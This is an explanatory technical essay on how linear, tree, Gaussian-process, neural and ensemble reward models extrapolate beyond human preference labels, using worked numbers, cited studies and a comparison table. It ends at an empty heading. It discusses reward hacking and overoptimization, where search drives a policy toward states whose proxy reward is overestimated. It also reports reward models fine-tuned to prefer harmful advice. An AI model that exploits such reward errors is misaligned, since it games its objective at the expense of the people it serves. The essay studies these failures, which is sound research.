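# How Linear, Tree, Gaussian-Process, Neural and Ensemble Reward Models Extrapolate Beyond Preference Data

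## Reward models, preference labels and unlabeled states

A reward model is a function that scores behavior, with higher scores for behavior people prefer. Engineers build one when they can recognize the behavior they want, such as a helpful answer to a question or a backflip by a simulated robot, but cannot write a formula for it. People compare pairs of examples and pick the better one in each, a learning algorithm fits the function to their choices, and a computer then searches for behavior that scores well. Most readers will know the method from chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) popularized its present form by applying it to Atari games and simulated robots.

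People cannot compare everything an agent does. In those early experiments they gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behavior, and the reward model had to score the rest. Its score for behavior that no one compared depends partly on the comparisons and partly on the model class. The model class is the family of functions from which engineers choose the reward model, together with the procedure that fits it. A linear model and a decision tree can both fit every human choice in a dataset and still rank two unfamiliar behaviors in opposite orders. The extrapolation rule of a fitted model of a given class is what it predicts away from its data.

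### From comparisons to a reward

Here, a "state" is whatever the reward model scores. In robotics that may be a single moment or a whole trajectory (a sequence of moments and actions), and in a chatbot it is a prompt and a response. Preference data are pairwise comparisons between states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. A person asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, and that choice is one label.

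Developers train the reward model on many such labels. For chatbots, they usually start with a trained language model and add a small linear layer that turns its internal summary of the text into one score, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They then adjust the policy, the system that produces the behavior, so that its outputs score higher. Christiano and colleagues ran these steps concurrently, sending clips from the current policy to human judges throughout training. Chatbot developers more often run the steps one after another, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

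The link between scores and choices is nearly always a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two states, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would give 95%.

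Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from the judges' choices. For each comparison the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and training lowers its average over the dataset. In the example the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to both, to make them 102 and 101, leaves the prediction at 73% and the loss unchanged. This is true of any constant added to every reward, so a reward of 5 is only good or bad relative to the rewards of other states. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero before using them. In chatbot data, the two responses normally answer the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and no comparison shows how the score of a poem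 relates to the score of a tax calculation. Scale, however, does affect the prediction. Doubling both rewards in the example raises it from 73% to 88%, which the data can contradict.

### A label on a trajectory is a label on a sum

In robotics and games, the judge usually watches two short clips (one to two seconds long in the 2017 experiments) and picks one. The reward model scores each moment, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the clips' total scores. Suppose a clip shows a robot reaching for a handle and then pulling it, and a total of 3 best fits the labels. A reward of 3 for the reach and 0 for the pull fits exactly as well as 0 for the reach and 3 for the pull. If the two actions always appear together, more labels won't show how to split the total between them, but labels on clips that contain only one of the actions will.

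This is the credit-assignment problem, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing full trajectories makes it worse, while comparing shorter segments eases it. But Christiano and colleagues found that single frames would have needed many more comparisons to reach the same result, since judges spend much of their time working out what is going on. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame.

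When a clip's rewards are summed, adding a constant c to the reward of every step adds c times the clip's length to its total. This cancels when the two clips are equally long, but not otherwise. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data determine the reward of every physically possible step if judges follow the formula exactly and there are unlimited comparisons among trajectory fragments of every length. These must include comparisons of a single step against an empty fragment. No real dataset comes close to meeting these conditions. Collectors mostly use a limited number of clips of one length, taken from whatever the policy happened to be doing.

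### Three kinds of unlabeled state

The support of the preference data is the region of states, or of their features, that the comparisons cover. A never-labeled state is one that appears in no comparison. Most never-labeled states cause no trouble because they closely resemble something a judge has seen. The problems arise with states outside the support, which fall into two kinds.

Suppose a robot carries cups across a kitchen. A feature map converts each state into the reward model's numerical inputs, which are the robot's speed and whether the cup is full. Judges have compared only trips with an empty cup, at speeds from 0.2 to 1 meter per second.

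- **Between labeled states.** A trip at 0.6 meters per second, when the data contain trips at 0.5 and 0.7, has labeled neighbors on both sides. Any sensible model class will give it a reward close to theirs.
- **Beyond the labeled range.** A trip at 3 meters per second has neighbors on one side only. If judges liked faster trips up to 1 meter per second, the labels leave open whether that preference continues, levels off or reverses.
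- **A feature that never varied.** A trip at 0.6 meters per second with a full cup has a familiar speed, but fullness was zero in every comparison. The data contain no trend in fullness to continue, not even a misleading one.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) includes a well-known test of a feature that doesn't vary in training. In its grid world, Lavaland, a designer writes a reward for maps of dirt, grass and targets, and the robot later meets a map with lava and drives straight through it. The reward is hand-written and involves no preference labels, but the gap is the same, because a lava penalty would have changed nothing on the training maps and its absence didn't show there. In a subtler version, two sensors always agree during training but disagree on some cells of the test map, so the difference between their readings never varied in training,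 even though each reading did.

Liu and colleagues point out that a linear reward model trained on pairwise data learns only from the difference in features within each pair. If judges compare full cups only with full cups and empty cups only with empty ones, fullness varies across the dataset but cancels within every comparison, so its weight is as untested as the weight on lava.

"Between" is also harder to define than it seems from the kitchen example. A common definition counts a point as between the data when it lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never lie in the hull. The language model LLaMA 7B represents a text with 4,096 numbers, so by that definition practically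 every new response is an extrapolation, including the harmless ones. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, use a definition based on the support of the training distribution and note that the two definitions do not fully agree. For large reward models, it is best to apply the three cases to each direction separately, because a response can be ordinary in tone, extreme in length and entirely new in subject.

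### What searches for high reward

The learned score is a proxy reward, an estimate of the true reward, which is what people value. An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high proxy reward.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from a policy, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It does not change the policy, so n controls how strongly it optimizes for that score.

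Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the policy to maximize its average proxy reward minus τ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy it started from. A larger τ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

A planner samples many action sequences, uses a model of the environment to predict where each would lead, and adds up the learned reward along the way. It executes the first part of the best sequence, then plans again. This is called model-predictive control, and *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) and *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) both used it for their agents.

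Any of these can reach overoptimization, where further search raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls.

### Missing data and noisy labels

Suppose 1,000 people judge the same pair of answers and 700 choose A. Another thousand labels would barely change the 70%. The split is label noise, which comes from the judges and the question, so collecting more data measures it but doesn't remove it. The uncertainty about the full cup is epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of data. Nobody has been asked about the full cup, and a few dozen comparisons might resolve the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same distinction between uncertainty from limited data and extrapolation and uncertainty from variability in human annotations.

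A standard reward model can predict 50% for a pair either because judges split evenly on such pairs or because nothing in its data bears on the choice, and its output is the same in both cases. *RewardUQ* (2026) identifies this as a gap in ordinary RLHF, whose reward models return a single number, and studies models that add upper and lower bounds to each reward.

Preference labels are very noisy. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77%, among annotators and between annotators and researchers, from three language-model projects. Some of the disagreement comes from carelessness and some from different views of what makes a good answer, but the usual formula treats both as chance. The formula also assumes that people make almost no errors when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues expected their contractors to make errors even then, so they added a 10% chance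 that a judge answers at random.

Skalse and colleagues show, however, that noise in the labels can be informative. Perfectly consistent judges reveal only which of two trajectories has the higher reward. If judges err at Bradley–Terry rates, their choices also reveal the size of the gap, because a 73% majority implies a smaller reward difference than a 95% majority.

### What held-out accuracy leaves untested

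The usual check on a reward model is to hold out some comparisons and count how often the model scores the preferred item higher. The held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so a good result is evidence that the model is accurate on items like those in the training data. An optimizer searches for the highest score it can find rather than sampling those items evenly, and an unusually high score is often an overestimate.

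A reward model's error can barely affect accuracy on held-out pairs and still often determine which response best-of-n sampling selects. Suppose 1 response in 100 has a quirk that the reward model overrates so much that the response outscores every normal one. Only about 2% of random held-out pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Best-of-n sampling selects a response with the quirk whenever it draws at least one, which happens 15% of the time with n = 16 and 92% of the time with n = 256.

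Reinforcement learning goes further, since cases that were absent from the original data can become common. Casper and colleagues write that reward models are typically inaccurate away from their training distribution, "which is precisely where the policy will learn to go."

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, compared how reward models for simulated robots performed on preference data and on the planner's candidate plans. One model, fitted to 500 synthetic comparisons of an arm opening a drawer, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the candidate plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. For a hopping robot, by contrast, a reward model with a per-step correlation of just 0.08 on the labeled data reached 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

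The most accurate reward model, trained on 300 pairs that one author had labeled by eye, scored 0.97 on held-out data but performed worst in planning. Under hard search, the planner never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the imitation policy it started from had opened it in 10 out of 10. Control experiments suggested that the problem lay in 55 pairs the author had marked "can't tell". When all the pairs were put in their true order, the planner opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, but it never did when only the decided pairs were corrected. A planner chooses among plans that differ slightly, and when the two authors compared 100 pairs of such plans, they called about 70% of them ties. Accuracy on pairs with an obvious winner is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can rank plans that are nearly equal.

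However, search can still help when the states visited lie outside the labeled data. On a window-opening task, it raised the true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, although most visited states were outside the labeled data even without search.

The evidence from language models is more divided. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a public test set for reward models, reports that accuracy on it strongly predicts how well a reward model works in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same base model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the same test set predicted reinforcement learning results poorly and correlated negatively with the policy's improvement. Accuracy on prompts from the training run was a much better predictor. The two results are compatible, since best-of-n sampling picks among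 responses that an unmodified model already writes, and those may resemble the responses in a benchmark.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that the choice of test pairs matters so much because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, which can differ substantially from those in existing benchmarks. Nobody can label these outputs for testing in advance, because the policy produces them only once optimization is under way.

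## Why the labels alone do not fix the reward of an unlabeled state

The labels cannot determine the reward of an unlabeled state by themselves, for three reasons that build on each other:

1. Comparisons constrain only the differences in reward among the states that judges compared.
2. If another state's reward is independent of those rewards, the labels leave its expected value where it stood before anyone labeled anything.
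3. Any other prediction for that state therefore rests on an assumed link between its reward and the rewards of labeled states, and the model class supplies the link.

Suppose explanations differ only in x, the number of worked examples they contain, and judges have compared explanations with x = 0, 1 and 2 many times. They prefer one example to none 73% of the time, two to one 62% of the time, and two to none 82% of the time. If x = 0 gets a reward of 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives x = 1 a reward of 1 and x = 2 a reward of 1.5. An optimizer can choose among x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10.

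The true reward, which the engineers don't know, is 1.25x − 0.25x², and it matches all three fitted rewards. It is still 1.5 at x = 3, but it falls to −12.5 at x = 10, where the examples make the explanation hard to find. The best choices are therefore x = 2 and x = 3.

### Comparisons constrain only differences

The likelihood of a dataset has one Bradley–Terry factor per comparison, and each factor depends only on the difference in reward between the two states compared. Neither r(3) nor r(10) appears in any factor, so setting r(10) to −1,000 or 1,000 would not change the predicted choice for any comparison in the dataset.

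Many smooth formulas also fit the labels perfectly. The expression x(x − 1)(x − 2) equals zero at all three labeled states, so adding any multiple of it to the true reward leaves the fit perfect. Adding 0.05 times the expression raises the reward only from 1.5 to 1.8 at x = 3, but from −12.5 to 23.5 at x = 10.

Even for labeled states, the labels fix the rewards only under certain conditions. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that comparisons among a finite set of items determine their rewards, up to one added constant, if the comparison graph is strongly connected. This graph has an arrow from the loser to the winner of every comparison, and it is strongly connected if the arrows lead from every item to every other, directly or through other items. The example meets the condition because each state sometimes wins and sometimes loses. If judges had preferred x = 2 every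 time, the likelihood would keep rising as r(2) grew, and no finite value would fit best. Language-model data often look like that, since many pairs get only one label. Regularization and the smoothness of the network then keep the fitted differences finite, so the model class already has some influence on the rewards of labeled states.

If no chain of comparisons connects two items, such as the earlier poem and tax calculation, they lie in separate pieces of the graph, and each piece has its own free constant. An unlabeled state forms a piece by itself, so the labels alone don't constrain its reward.

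According to Skalse and colleagues, even unlimited comparisons of trajectories that start where the agent normally starts place no constraint on the reward of transitions the agent cannot reach. If engineers then use the reward model in an environment with very different reachable states, its output "will mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", meaning the assumptions that lead the algorithm to prefer one function over others that fit equally well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the inference from labels to rewards as "underdetermined outside the coverage of the data".

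### Independent rewards stay at their prior value

Any reward at x = 10 is consistent with the labels. The labels may still make some values more likely than others, depending on how the rewards of different states are related.

In the simplest case, the rewards of different responses are unrelated. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this case as an idealized model of RLHF in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They draw the reward of each possible response independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Collectors pick the pairs to compare without knowing anything about the rewards.

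Let D be the labels and let u be a state that appears in no comparison. D depends only on the rewards of the compared states and on the judges' random errors, and r(u) is independent of both. It follows that

P(D | r(u) = v) = P(D) for every value v, so by Bayes' rule P(r(u) = v | D) = P(r(u) = v),

and therefore E[r(u) | D] = E[r(u)] = μ.

Labeling other states leaves the whole distribution of r(u) unchanged, including its spread, no matter how many labels there are. This holds only under the condition on how collectors pick pairs. If they compared only responses they already suspected were good, a response's absence from the dataset would be evidence that its reward is low.

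If rewards are independent across states, an optimizer gains nothing, on average, by choosing an unlabeled state. Aouad and colleagues use this fact to bound how much reward a given number of comparisons can add. In the example, suppose all five states have independent normal rewards with the same mean μ and the same variance. The comparisons fix the differences among x = 0, 1 and 2 but give no information about the average of the three, whose expected value stays at μ. Their expected rewards are then μ − 0.83, μ + 0.17 and μ + 0.67, while those of x = 3 and x = 10 remain at μ. Someone who assumed independence would therefore choose x = 2, and would choose an unlabeled state only to gather more labels.

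### The model class supplies the link

A reward model that treated each response's reward as independent of the others would be a lookup table, useless for any response it had not seen. Practical models assume that some rewards are related. *ResponseRank* describes a common version of this assumption: if r(a) is greater than r(b), and c closely resembles b, then a smooth network will tend to make r(a) greater than r(c) as well. The extension from b to c comes from the network, since the labels compare only a with b.

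Model classes differ in how far from a labeled state its label still affects predictions. In a linear model with one feature, the rewards of two different states determine all the others. For example, r(10) must equal r(0) + 10 × (r(1) − r(0)). A Gaussian process has a kernel, a function that gives the correlation between the rewards of any two states before anyone labels them. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale 1, states a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2). That is 0.61 between x = 2 and x = 3, but about 10⁻¹⁴ between x = 2 and x = 10. At x = 10 the Gaussian process therefore behaves almost exactly like the independence model, and its prediction nearly equals its prior.

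Here is what four models predict from the same three fitted rewards:

- **A least-squares line** has a slope of 0.75 and predicts 2.33 at x = 3 and 7.58 at x = 10. It misses the labeled rewards slightly, by at most 0.17.
- **A piecewise-linear network** joins the three points with straight segments and continues the last one, which has a slope of 0.5. It predicts 2.0 and 5.5.
- **A tree** with a separate box for each labeled state repeats the value of the last box, 1.5, at both new states.
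- **A Gaussian process** with prior mean 0, variance 1, no label noise and the kernel above predicts 0.81 ± 0.72 and 0 ± 1, where the second number is a standard deviation.

All four models overestimate the reward at x = 10 by at least 12.5 points. More held-out comparisons among x = 0, 1 and 2 would not reveal this error, because they all rank those states correctly.

A model class that correctly links labeled states to unlabeled ones would predict every reward correctly. The only quadratic curve through the three points is the true reward, so a quadratic model predicts −12.5 at x = 10 even though the data include no label there. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. A very wide polynomial network of degree two recovers a purely quadratic target everywhere, provided that the training points include one unit step in each direction along every axis. An ordinary fully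 connected ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line instead. Both networks can fit the training data, and an engineer with only the three labels would have no grounds for preferring the quadratic.

### Real rewards have structure

One objection is that nobody thinks the rewards of different states are independent. An explanation with three examples is similar to one with two, so judges will probably like them about equally.

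Machine learning researchers have had this argument before, about the no-free-lunch theorems that Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. Someone tastes six and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty, so there are four possible answers. Any prediction is entirely right in one case, half right in two and entirely wrong in one. If all four cases are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of one half, the same as guessing.

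The result depends on treating the four cases as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) notes that, on this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree that the assumption amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and they argue that Wolpert never justified it. Real data are also evidence against it, because real datasets are highly compressible while almost all data drawn uniformly at random are not, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Neural networks also favor simple functions, which helps explain why they work.

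This reply refutes the claim that real rewards are independent, but the argument about labels doesn't depend on that claim. It needs only the conditional claim that if r(10) had no link to the rewards of the labeled states, the labels would leave it at its prior value. Anything that moves the prediction away from that value therefore includes an assumption about the link. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker lesson of the theorems that supports this argument: for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it fails and another algorithm succeeds. They add that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, and that their guarantees hold relative to the model. Choosing a reward model's class means choosing that second input.

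A general preference for simplicity doesn't determine which function to choose either. A straight line, a step function and a quadratic are all simple, and in the example they predict 7.58, 1.5 and −12.5 at x = 10. An engineer would have to know the reward's structure to get the right answer, but all three functions fit the three labels to within 0.17.

### Pretrained features carry evidence of their own

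A better objection is that reward models for language models start from a network already trained on a large amount of text, much of it about what people like and dislike. Some of that text surely includes complaints about explanations that never get to the point. The network may therefore contain evidence about x = 10 that the preference labels lack.

Some experiments support this objection. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, trained reward models on preferences in one language and used them to train policies in other languages. In the best setting, people preferred the resulting models to unaligned ones in more than 70% of cases. A reward model trained on a different language sometimes worked better than one trained on the policy's own language. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tuned the language model LLaMA-30B to judge responses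 to Python programming instructions. It then judged answers to US history questions with 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

None of this contradicts the argument about what the labels can do alone, because pretraining is a second source of information. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that a proxy reward can hold no more information about the true reward than the message the designer supplies. For a pretrained reward model, that message must include both the text and the comparisons. The practical issue is how much of the link learned from text reflects what people prefer.

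The reward a model gives an unlabeled state is partly arbitrary. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of the same language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preferences, producing 25 reward models with nearly equal accuracy on held-out pairs. Yet on summaries and on assistant dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose a different winner from 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of those winners may have been about equally good, but a random seed contains no information about human preferences, so any difference that comes from the seed isn't evidence about them.

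Other differences are systematic. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom". In the paper's own controlled training runs, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap between Gemma and Llama reward models. That amount did not close the gap between Qwen-based reward models and either of the other families. At least one of the developer's two models must be wrong about any given group of people, and the labels they shared did not determine which.

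Clymer and colleagues call their 84% figure misleading. Their reward models tended to favor text that a language model finds predictable, which is usually also the better answer. When the more predictable text was the worse answer, the models often failed. The prompt in one such test includes an instruction not to answer in capital letters and a statement that the model would receive $100 if it did. On 6 of the 15 hardest tests, even the methods that beat standard fine-tuning performed near or below chance.

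When a reward model strongly links labeled and unlabeled states, bad labels also distort the rewards of the unlabeled ones. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs from either medicine or finance, labeled to favor harmful advice. In seven fields absent from those pairs, such as law and home repair, the model then preferred the harmful answer in 86% to 97% of cases, up from 0% before fine-tuning. A control model that learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers still preferred sound advice in most cases. Pretraining had linked harmful advice across fields, so learning to prefer it in one field led the model to prefer it in others.

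Pretrained features give the assumed link between labeled and unlabeled states a much better basis than the kernel or the straight line in the example. That link could still be wrong in a new direction, and testing it there requires labels from that direction.

### What the optimizer chooses

In the example, the optimizer chooses the state with the highest score out of five. The line and the piecewise-linear network both lead it to choose x = 10, the worst of the five. Without x = 10 on the list, both would have led it to choose x = 3, which is as good as x = 2. The line's error grows from a harmless 0.83 at x = 3, one step beyond the data, to about 20 at x = 10, eight steps beyond, where it leads to the worst choice.

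The tree gives x = 2, 3 and 10 the same score. If the optimizer breaks the tie at random, the average true reward is about −3.2. With the Gaussian process, the optimizer chooses x = 2, which has a true reward of 1.5.

That success is partly luck. If the engineer subtracts 1.5 from every fitted reward, the three labeled states score −1.5, −0.5 and 0, and the fit to the comparisons is unchanged. But the Gaussian process still has a prior mean of 0, so it predicts 0 at x = 10, the same as the best labeled state. Subtracting one more point puts x = 10 above all three labeled states. This happens because the engineer treats the fitted rewards as measurements with a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't provide. If the engineer fits the same Gaussian process to the differences instead, x = 2 scores 0.78 above x = 10 whatever the shift.

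The missing zero also causes problems when combining reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that they could not sensibly take the median or minimum of several models' scores if each model had its own constant for each prompt, so they added a training term that pushes the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead adds judgments of single responses against two fixed thresholds. Its model also learns how much each response's reward varies, which leaves the scale undetermined as well as the zero, and the paper proves that the added judgments determine both.

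Disagreement among the trees in an ensemble does not reveal that x = 10 is unfamiliar. Suppose an engineer builds many trees, each from a sample of three states drawn with replacement from the three labeled ones. Of the 27 equally likely samples, 19 include x = 2, and the resulting trees predict 1.5 at x = 10. In 7 samples the highest state is x = 1 and the prediction is 1, and in the remaining sample the prediction is 0. The average prediction is 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.34. Both figures are the same at x = 2, because x = 2 lies on the same side of every split as x = 10 and each tree therefore gives the two states the same score. Judges compared x = 2 many times and nobody has seen x = 10, but a penalty for disagreement lowers both scores equally and leaves the two states tied.

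The ranking of the models also depends on the true reward. If judges' liking had kept rising by 0.5 per example, x = 10 would have been worth 5.5. The line and the network would then have chosen correctly, and the Gaussian process would have given up 4 points by staying at x = 2. The three labels would have been the same. With the true reward of the example, the choices are as follows (± marks one standard deviation):

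| Model | Score at x = 2 | Score at x = 3 | Score at x = 10 | Optimizer's choice | True reward of the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least-squares line | 1.58 | 2.33 | 7.58 | x = 10 | −12.5 |
| Piecewise-linear network | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.5 | x = 10 | −12.5 |
| Tree | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie: x = 2, 3 or 10 | 1.5, 1.5 or −12.5 |
| Bootstrap trees | 1.31 ± 0.34 | 1.31 ± 0.34 | 1.31 ± 0.34 | tie: x = 2, 3 or 10 | 1.5, 1.5 or −12.5 |
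| Gaussian process | 1.5 ± 0 | 0.81 ± 0.72 | 0 ± 1 | x = 2 | 1.5 |
| Gaussian process, rewards shifted down by 1.5 | 0 ± 0 | −0.06 ± 0.72 | 0 ± 1 | tie: x = 2 or 10 | 1.5 or −12.5 (before the shift) |

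## Linear reward models

A linear reward model scores a state with a weighted sum of its features:

r(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The feature map φ defines the k features, and fitting chooses their weights, w. A trajectory's reward is the dot product of w and the trajectory's summed features. Linear rewards are common in robotics because a few dozen labels can be enough to estimate a handful of weights, and because an engineer can read each weight as the change in reward per unit of a feature, such as the robot's speed or its distance from a laptop.

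### Straight-line extrapolation

Moving a state's features a distance t in a direction d changes its predicted reward by t(w · d). The rate is the same everywhere, so predictions rise or fall without limit in every direction that isn't perpendicular to w, and they rise fastest along w.

Suppose the kitchen robot's fitted weight on speed is 2. A trip at 3 meters per second, far faster than any labeled trip, then scores 4 points more than a trip at 1 meter per second. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts that judges would choose the faster trip 98% of the time.

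A Bayesian linear model replaces the single weight with a probability distribution, which only partly restrains extrapolation. If the weight is 2 ± 0.3, the advantage of 3 meters per second over 1 is 4 ± 0.6, and the advantage of 11 over 1 is 20 ± 3. The estimated advantage and its uncertainty both grow in proportion to the difference in speed. After subtracting two standard deviations, the advantages are still 2.8 and 14, so an optimizer that uses these pessimistic estimates still picks the fastest trip. The distribution accounts for uncertainty about the slope but not about whether the relationship stays linear.

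### Weights that no comparison tests

The predicted choice for a pair is σ(w · Δ), where Δ is the difference between the two items' features. A feature that never differs within a pair, such as the full cup, drops out of the formula, so any weight on it fits the preference data equally well.

Preference data can also fail to determine how weight is divided between features. If two sensors give the same reading as each other throughout the comparison data, only the sum of their weights affects the fit, so the weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) all fit equally well. On a cell where the first sensor reads 1 and the second reads 0, these weights give rewards of 1, 0.5 and 3.

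The fitting procedure fills this gap:

- **Plain gradient descent** leaves an untested weight at its starting value, because its gradient is always zero.
- **A ridge penalty**, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, sets it to zero, since any other value costs more and fits no better. It gives the two sensors equal weights.
- **Bayesian inference** returns the prior for that weight unchanged, provided that the prior treats the weights as independent.

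A linear reward model that gives a new feature zero weight still ranks it above features with negative weights and below those with positive weights. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) trained a simulated ground vehicle on human driving in an area with no mud. The maximum-likelihood weights were 0.567 for asphalt, −0.304 for grass and 0 for mud, so mud scored higher than grass. The vehicle spent 31%, 17% and 90% of its time in mud in three test scenarios. A Bayesian version with a uniform prior reduced those figures to 21%, 0% and 0%.

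Much of that caution came from the prior. The method assigns the lowest allowed weight to any terrain whose uncertainty reaches 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mud reached only 0.981, so it received its expected weight, −0.687. Before any data, the expected weight was −0.5, the average of the allowed weights −2, −1, 0 and 1. If the allowed weights had been −1, 0, 1 and 2, it would have been +0.5.

More human input can determine an untested weight if the robot asks about the right feature. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that demonstrations alone don't show whether a person didn't care about a feature or just didn't attend to it. Their robot looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations, names them and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the normalized reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the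 feature. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it only showed people its current behavior.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the demonstrations with comparisons. It gives the neglected features a flat prior, which makes questions about those features the most informative. In simulation, this beat standard active learning by 13% after five questions. The robot can also tell people to judge only the neglected features, but their answers then give no information about how to weigh those features against the others. With one neglected feature, performance under that instruction peaked after a few questions and then declined.

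*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a person's language instruction to mask the features that shouldn't matter. Feeding the instruction to the reward network wasn't enough, because the network overfitted to spurious correlations.

### Perfectly separable preferences

A linear model's weights can grow toward infinity when preferences are separable, meaning that some weight vector scores the chosen item higher in every pair. Multiplying that vector by any number above 1 lowers the loss. Unanimous judges can push a fitted reward toward infinity in the same way, as in the earlier example.

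Suppose judges always pick the faster trip and the trips in each pair differ in speed by 0.5 meters per second. A speed weight of 2 gives a loss of 0.31 per comparison, a weight of 10 gives 0.007, and a weight of 20 gives 0.00005. Across these weights, the predicted advantage of a trip at 3 meters per second over one at 1 meter per second grows from 4 to 20 to 40.

Preference pairs are always separable when their feature differences are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as pairs. Some w then makes w · Δ equal to 1 for every pair. A linear layer with 4,096 inputs can therefore fit up to 4,096 such pairs perfectly, even if the labels are random.

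The overall scale of the weights doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which uses only the ranking. It does matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient τ by 10. A ridge penalty, early stopping, or a fixed length for the weight vector w keeps the weights finite.

### The best state lies on the boundary

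Suppose an optimizer can reach any combination of features in a bounded convex region, including its boundary. If the weight vector w is not zero, a small enough step along w from any interior point stays in the region and raises the reward, so the maximum lies on the boundary.

If the kitchen robot can travel at 0 to 3 meters per second with a cup anywhere from empty to full, the region is a rectangle. The labels cover part of one edge, where the cup is empty. If the weight on speed is positive, the optimizer chooses 3 meters per second. If the weight on fullness is also positive, even if it is just left over from random initialization, the optimizer chooses the corner with a full cup.

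The average features of randomized policies fill a convex region, though the features of individual trajectories rarely do. An agent that follows one policy with probability p and another the rest of the time has average features on the line between those of the two policies. With a linear reward, some policy at an extreme point of the region is therefore always among the best.

An extreme feature value can correspond to an ordinary physical state. If the engineer replaces speed with its distance from 0.8 meters per second and gives that distance a negative weight, the reward is highest at a distance of zero, which is the feature's minimum but an ordinary speed. The engineer has to know the preferred speed to write such a feature. A maximum at the boundary is also harmless if the optimizer must stay within the convex hull of the labeled states, because at least one labeled state then attains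 the highest reward.

### Inverse Reward Design

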